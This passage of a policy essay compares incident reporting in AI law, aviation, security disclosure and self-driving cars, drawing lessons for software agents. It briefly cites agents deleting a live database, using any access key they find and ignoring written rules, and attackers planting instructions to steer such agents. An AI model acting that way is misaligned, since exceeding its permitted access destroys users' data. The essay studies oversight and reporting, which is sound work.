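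New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version would have tied reports to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, but the final version uses California's definition. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days. According to Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*, the deadline is short enough to require automatic detection.

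None of these laws would have required a report on the PocketOS deletion. No one died, booking software for car rentals isn't a high-risk use, and the loss was far below a billion dollars. European privacy law may require a firm that accidentally loses personal data to tell its data-protection authority within 72 hours, but the report needn't explain why an agent deleted the data.

The public may learn little even from accidents serious enough to report. California exempts the reports from its public-records law. The AI Office will publish the main points of decisions finding that a high-risk system broke the rules, but a firm can have a serious accident without breaking any. The earlier calculation of the best adoption speed assumed that a planner hears of harms and acts on them. These laws make that more likely for disasters than for deleted databases, and they do less to help the next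 firm choose an agent.

### What aviation gets from keeping names secret

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

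The American government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976. It works roughly like this:

1. A pilot, air-traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of something that went wrong or nearly did.
2. Experts read it and may call the reporter with questions.
3. They remove the name and other identifying details, and return the part of the form that carries the name.
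4. They alert anyone who can fix an urgent hazard, and add many of the accounts to a public database.

The FAA, the aviation regulator, can't use these reports to punish the people who send them. If a reporter broke a rule unintentionally, the FAA will normally waive the penalty if they filed the report within ten days and have no recent violations. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. The FAA first tried to run a reporting system itself, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over.

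NASA has received over two million reports this way. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that, because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't be used to measure how often something happens or whether it is becoming more common. The anaesthesiologists' closed claims had a similar weakness.

Confidential reporting of agent failures would be most useful for near misses, which hardly appear in the Agent Incident Registry. An engineer who notices that an agent almost deleted a live database has no reason to publish, since nobody was harmed who would demand an explanation. A short confidential form might be enough to get these cases reported, provided employers don't punish people for filling it in.

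The rest is harder to copy. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but no agency can easily waive the damages that a clinic might claim from a dental-software firm. Removing names also works better for pilots than for products. Readers can learn from a pilot's mistake without knowing who made it, but they may need to know which agent deleted a database and which host allowed it. With so few large vendors, an anonymous account might identify the product anyway.

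It therefore seems best to publish the product's name but hide the deployer's. Deployers would be more willing to report, and their reports would still help the vendor's other customers. Vendors would like this less, so vendor reports would probably have to be compulsory. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation rules, which combine compulsory and voluntary reports with protection for the people who make them, showing that a duty to report can coexist with a promise not to punish honest mistakes.

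### Publishing without helping attackers

Software companies balance secrecy and openness differently. A researcher who finds a security flaw tells the vendor privately and gives it time to fix the flaw, often 90 days, before publishing. The flaw usually gets a public number so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. The delay protects customers while the vendor works on a fix, and because it has a deadline, the vendor can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

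This works well for flaws like EchoLeak, which the vendor can fix for all its customers at once. It works less well for a model's general tendency to ignore written rules, which the developer may not be able to fix in 90 days or even a year. Meanwhile, customers can protect themselves only if they know about the problem, so a long silence helps the vendor more than it helps them.

Accounts of accidents also tend to help attackers less than accounts of attacks do. Knowing that a hosting company deleted backups along with the data helps all of its customers, but is of little use to a criminal who has no access key. One exception is a report that an agent will use any key it finds, because an attacker may then try to plant instructions that send it looking for one. Such a report can still describe the weakness and the remedy but leave out the exact wording that triggers the weakness, much as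 Kumar and colleagues include short quotations in their registry but no new attack code.

Attackers could target the reporting system itself. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might break into a firm partly to force it to reveal secrets in its report, or design an attack that leaves no trace in the required logs. Publishing only totals doesn't remove the danger, because someone could file invented reports and use the change in the total to work out what a competitor reported. Firms therefore need to record much more than they publish, and to store the records where the agent can't alter them.

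Pustozerova and colleagues suggest protecting privacy by publishing broad categories instead of written accounts, with enough reports in each category that nobody can identify a single firm. But readers may not learn much from broad categories. "Unauthorised deletion" is safe to publish, but a dental-software firm couldn't act on it. If the firm read "The agent found a key in an unrelated file, and the key could delete the backups too", it would know what to check immediately, but that account reveals more about the victim.

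## Self-driving cars, where crash reporting is compulsory

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has required companies to report crashes involving their self-driving cars, and it publishes the reports. Waymo, which runs robotaxis (taxis with nobody in the driver's seat), also publishes how far its cars drive, so anyone can calculate its crashes per mile. Outsiders can't calculate a similar rate for software agents, whose accidents American firms can usually keep to themselves. Like the more worrying software agents, robotaxis act among strangers who never chose to deal with them.

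### What companies have to report

The Standing General Order requires 106 named companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes. Ordinary car owners don't have to report anything. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), is stricter for cars that can drive themselves entirely than for cars with driver assistance, which steer and brake while a person watches the road.

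| What happened in the crash | Self-driving system | Driver assistance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report | Report | Five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Report | No report for this alone | Five days |
| Damage above $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |

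A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whoever was at fault. Companies must report alleged crashes without waiting to verify them, and the five-day reporting period begins when they hear of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

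Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Rivals would learn the most from these details. Researchers who read the written accounts from 2021 to 2024 found that companies had blacked out at least part of nearly all of them, and the entire text of some.

An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 eased the reporting requirements. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Operators of self-driving cars also had to report any physical contact, however slight, so even scraping a car's underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. A new damage threshold exempts many such crashes, and two companies no longer have to file the same report about one crash. Consumer Reports objected to another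 change, under which a driver-assistance crash is no longer reportable merely because a vehicle needed towing.

NHTSA has since decided to leave the order as it is. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026), the agency declined requests to collect data on mileage and near misses. It regards the order as an early warning of defects, not as a way to compare companies, and says it can ask for mileage during an investigation. It plans to turn the order, which would otherwise expire in April 2028, into a permanent regulation. OMB, the White House budget office, lists a separate planned rule that would seek public comment on how to assess the safety of automated driving.

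The reporting is cheap. NHTSA estimates two hours per report and 19,208 hours a year for the whole industry, or roughly ten full-time jobs.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 reports and narrowed them to 736 crashes by removing duplicates and incidents outside its scope. Human drivers don't report every minor crash to the police, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which covered about 50 million miles.

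Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now covers 271.3 million driverless miles. The method comes from papers by Waymo staff, beginning with Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023). A third comparison, by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, uses insurance claims from other people who said the cars had injured them or damaged their property. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises its results.

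| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Difference for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for where Waymo drives | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
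| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Liability claims against human drivers | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims |

None of these comparisons includes motorways. In the IIHS study, the 68% difference has a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%, so chance doesn't explain it. Waymo's 95% reduction is based on three serious crashes, compared with the 58 its benchmark predicts. If the benchmark is right, the uncertainty in a count of three puts the true reduction between about 85% and 99%.

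The choice of human benchmark affects the comparison more than chance does. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS uses 1.27. Waymo's benchmark adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars mostly drive. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, where Waymo's taxis did not then operate. Both choices are defensible. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's injury crash rate in the city, 0.67 per million miles, is about half the human rate.

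Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on what drivers tell the police, and a liability claim implies that somebody blamed the car. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with recent car models, which have better safety equipment than the average car on the road. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% for property claims and 90% for injury claims. But Waymo faced only two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from the benchmark, so the exact percentage for injuries is uncertain.

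Waymo was involved in all three comparisons. Its staff helped write the insurance study, and Teoh and colleagues had to trust its mileage figures. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo employees to write guidance on this kind of research. Still, the crash reports are public, false ones carry heavy penalties, and three methods with different weaknesses produce similar results. Waymo's cars almost certainly crash less often than human drivers do on the streets where the cars operate.

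### What the comparisons leave out

Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in one about every 45 million miles. A fleet with that rate would have about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. In 271 million miles, it would be expected to have about six. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to show a significant difference.

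The results also cover only one company, because no other operator publishes enough mileage data. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS data that people would probably have reported to the police. That would be close to the average human rate across the study's cities if its cars had driven 10 million miles, but twice that rate if they had driven 5 million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash each company has, which doesn't require mileage data, but a company with a reassuring mix of crashes could still crash far too often.

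A cumulative average can also hide recent changes. Waymo drove roughly a third of its miles in the first half of 2026, so if it had released a worse version of its software that spring, the average would have changed only gradually. A cumulative average for AI agents could hide a bad update in the same way.

None of these figures include harms that occur without a crash, such as injury to a patient whose ambulance arrives late because a robotaxi is blocking the road. In July 2026 federal officials urged developers to stop their cars getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

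### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi braked but ran into her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet.

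Cruise met several regulators the next day. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate. Staff planned to play the full video and rely on it to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection seems to have disrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency and did not receive the full video until 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department everything. Its early written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

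California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. It recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaves after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine senior people and cut about a quarter of its staff. The penalties came later:

- California's Public Utilities Commission imposed $112,500.
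- NHTSA imposed $1.5 million for the incomplete reports.
- Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

These penalties were for what Cruise failed to disclose, not for hitting anyone. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016.

The woman suffered the most, with severe injuries. Cruise reportedly settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, several times the combined penalties. General Motors' shareholders and Cruise's employees bore most of the other losses. Cruise had spent most of the $10 billion before the crash and was already losing money, so the crash doesn't account for the full amount. But Cruise might have survived if it had fully described the crash on the first day. California's suspension order cited both the danger of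 the cars and the misleading account, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

A duty to report didn't stop a company from leaving out the most important fact, but it gave regulators a written report to compare with the video and a clear offence to punish. They could make that comparison within weeks because the accident happened on a public street, with an injured woman, an emergency crew and cameras. If an agent had instead damaged a company's records, the company might have held the only evidence.

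### Whether one company's crash made the others safer

Every rival could learn from Cruise's recall notice that a car may need to stay where it is after hitting someone. Outsiders can't easily tell how many rivals changed their software, because such changes usually become public only through a recall.

The crash rates don't show whether Waymo learned from the Cruise crash. Teoh and colleagues give Waymo 1.75 police-reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, the first full year after the Cruise crash. The rate fell by about a third, but with only 16 crashes in 2023, the fall could well be chance. Waymo was also learning from its own mistakes. In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other, because a tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle and the software misjudged where the pickup would go. Waymo corrected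 the software across its fleet and later filed a recall. Such learning within one company is much easier to find than learning between companies.

Investigators can make a crash's lessons far easier for other companies to use. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't punish anyone for them, published a full report. The software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the human supervisor was looking at a phone. With these findings, competitors could check their own cars and supervisors for the same faults. The Board is now investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries.

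Regulators can also respond to a few companies' failures by making demands of every company, as with the emergency vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the federal government was working on new requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave, in response to mishaps. If those requirements work, later companies will benefit from the lessons of the early crashes even if they never studied them.

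Cruise's mistake may also have hurt its rivals. Teoh and colleagues judge that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence in the technology. So a careful company suffers when a careless one has an accident, which gives it a reason to want careless companies regulated. Other companies clearly had access to the lessons from these crashes, but the evidence that those lessons prevented later crashes is weak.

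### What software agents could copy

Several conditions make the robotaxi record useful, and software agents meet few of them at present:

| Condition | Self-driving cars | Software agents now | Could agents have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to report ordinary accidents | Yes | No, the existing laws mainly cover severe harm | Yes |
| A known amount of use | Only for Waymo, which volunteers it | Vendors hold counts but rarely publish them beside accidents | Yes |
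| Harm that is hard to hide | Usually | Rarely | Only in part |
| One main regulator | Yes, alongside the states | No | With difficulty |
| Few companies to watch | Yes | Few large vendors, but a great many deployers | Yes, if vendors do the reporting |
| A human record to compare with | Yes, from police reports | No | For a few tasks |

The duty to report would be the simplest rule to copy for AI agents. NHTSA avoided arguments about blame by counting every crash in which the system was on. A regulator could likewise require a report whenever someone complains that an agent deleted, paid or sent something it shouldn't have, even if the customer's own settings contributed. NHTSA's broad definition of notice would also help, because an agent's maker would have to report an accident once a customer wrote in about it, even if it found nothing wrong in its own logs.

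Agents also need a unit for measuring error rates, as cars have the mile. Tasks are a poor unit, since one may take ten seconds and another all night, and reading a file is much safer than deleting one. Counting risky actions would be better. If an agent's maker records 40 million deletions in a quarter and 20 complaints about wrong ones, it can publish a rate of 0.5 complaints per million deletions, with separate rates for each version of the model. The true error rate would be higher because some customers never complain, but a sudden jump in complaints after an update would still suggest a problem.

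Teoh and colleagues suggest improvements to the car data that would suit agents too. They want mileage reported by month and place, separately for driverless and supervised driving. They also want standard codes for damage and a ban on redacting an entire crash account. The equivalent for agents would be monthly counts of each kind of action, split by whether a person had approved it, and a short list of standard outcomes such as "data lost for good" and "data restored within a day". Reading every account by hand was already becoming unmanageable with several hundred car crashes a year. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

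Harm done by agents is easier to hide than a car crash, and this is the hardest difference to overcome. NHTSA checks companies' reports against police records, news stories and drivers' complaints, but a regulator of agents would have no police records. It could compare vendors' reports with deployers' complaints and insurance claims, much as the Swiss Re study provides a check on Waymo's crash figures. That would catch deleted databases better than errors nobody notices, such as an agent that slightly overpays a supplier every month.

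The lack of a single regulator may matter less than it seems. If an agent harmed a patient, a bank customer and a car-rental firm, different authorities would deal with each case, but they could all use the same reporting form and send copies to one office, as police in many states already send crash records to researchers. The authorities would do well to agree on the form first, because police records differ so much between states that the IIHS team had to use place names to locate many of the Californian crashes.

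Even with all this, nobody could tell whether agents are safer than the people they replace, because firms don't record how often their employees make mistakes like deleting the wrong database. A vendor's accident rate could still help a dental-software firm choose between two agents or decide whether to accept an update.
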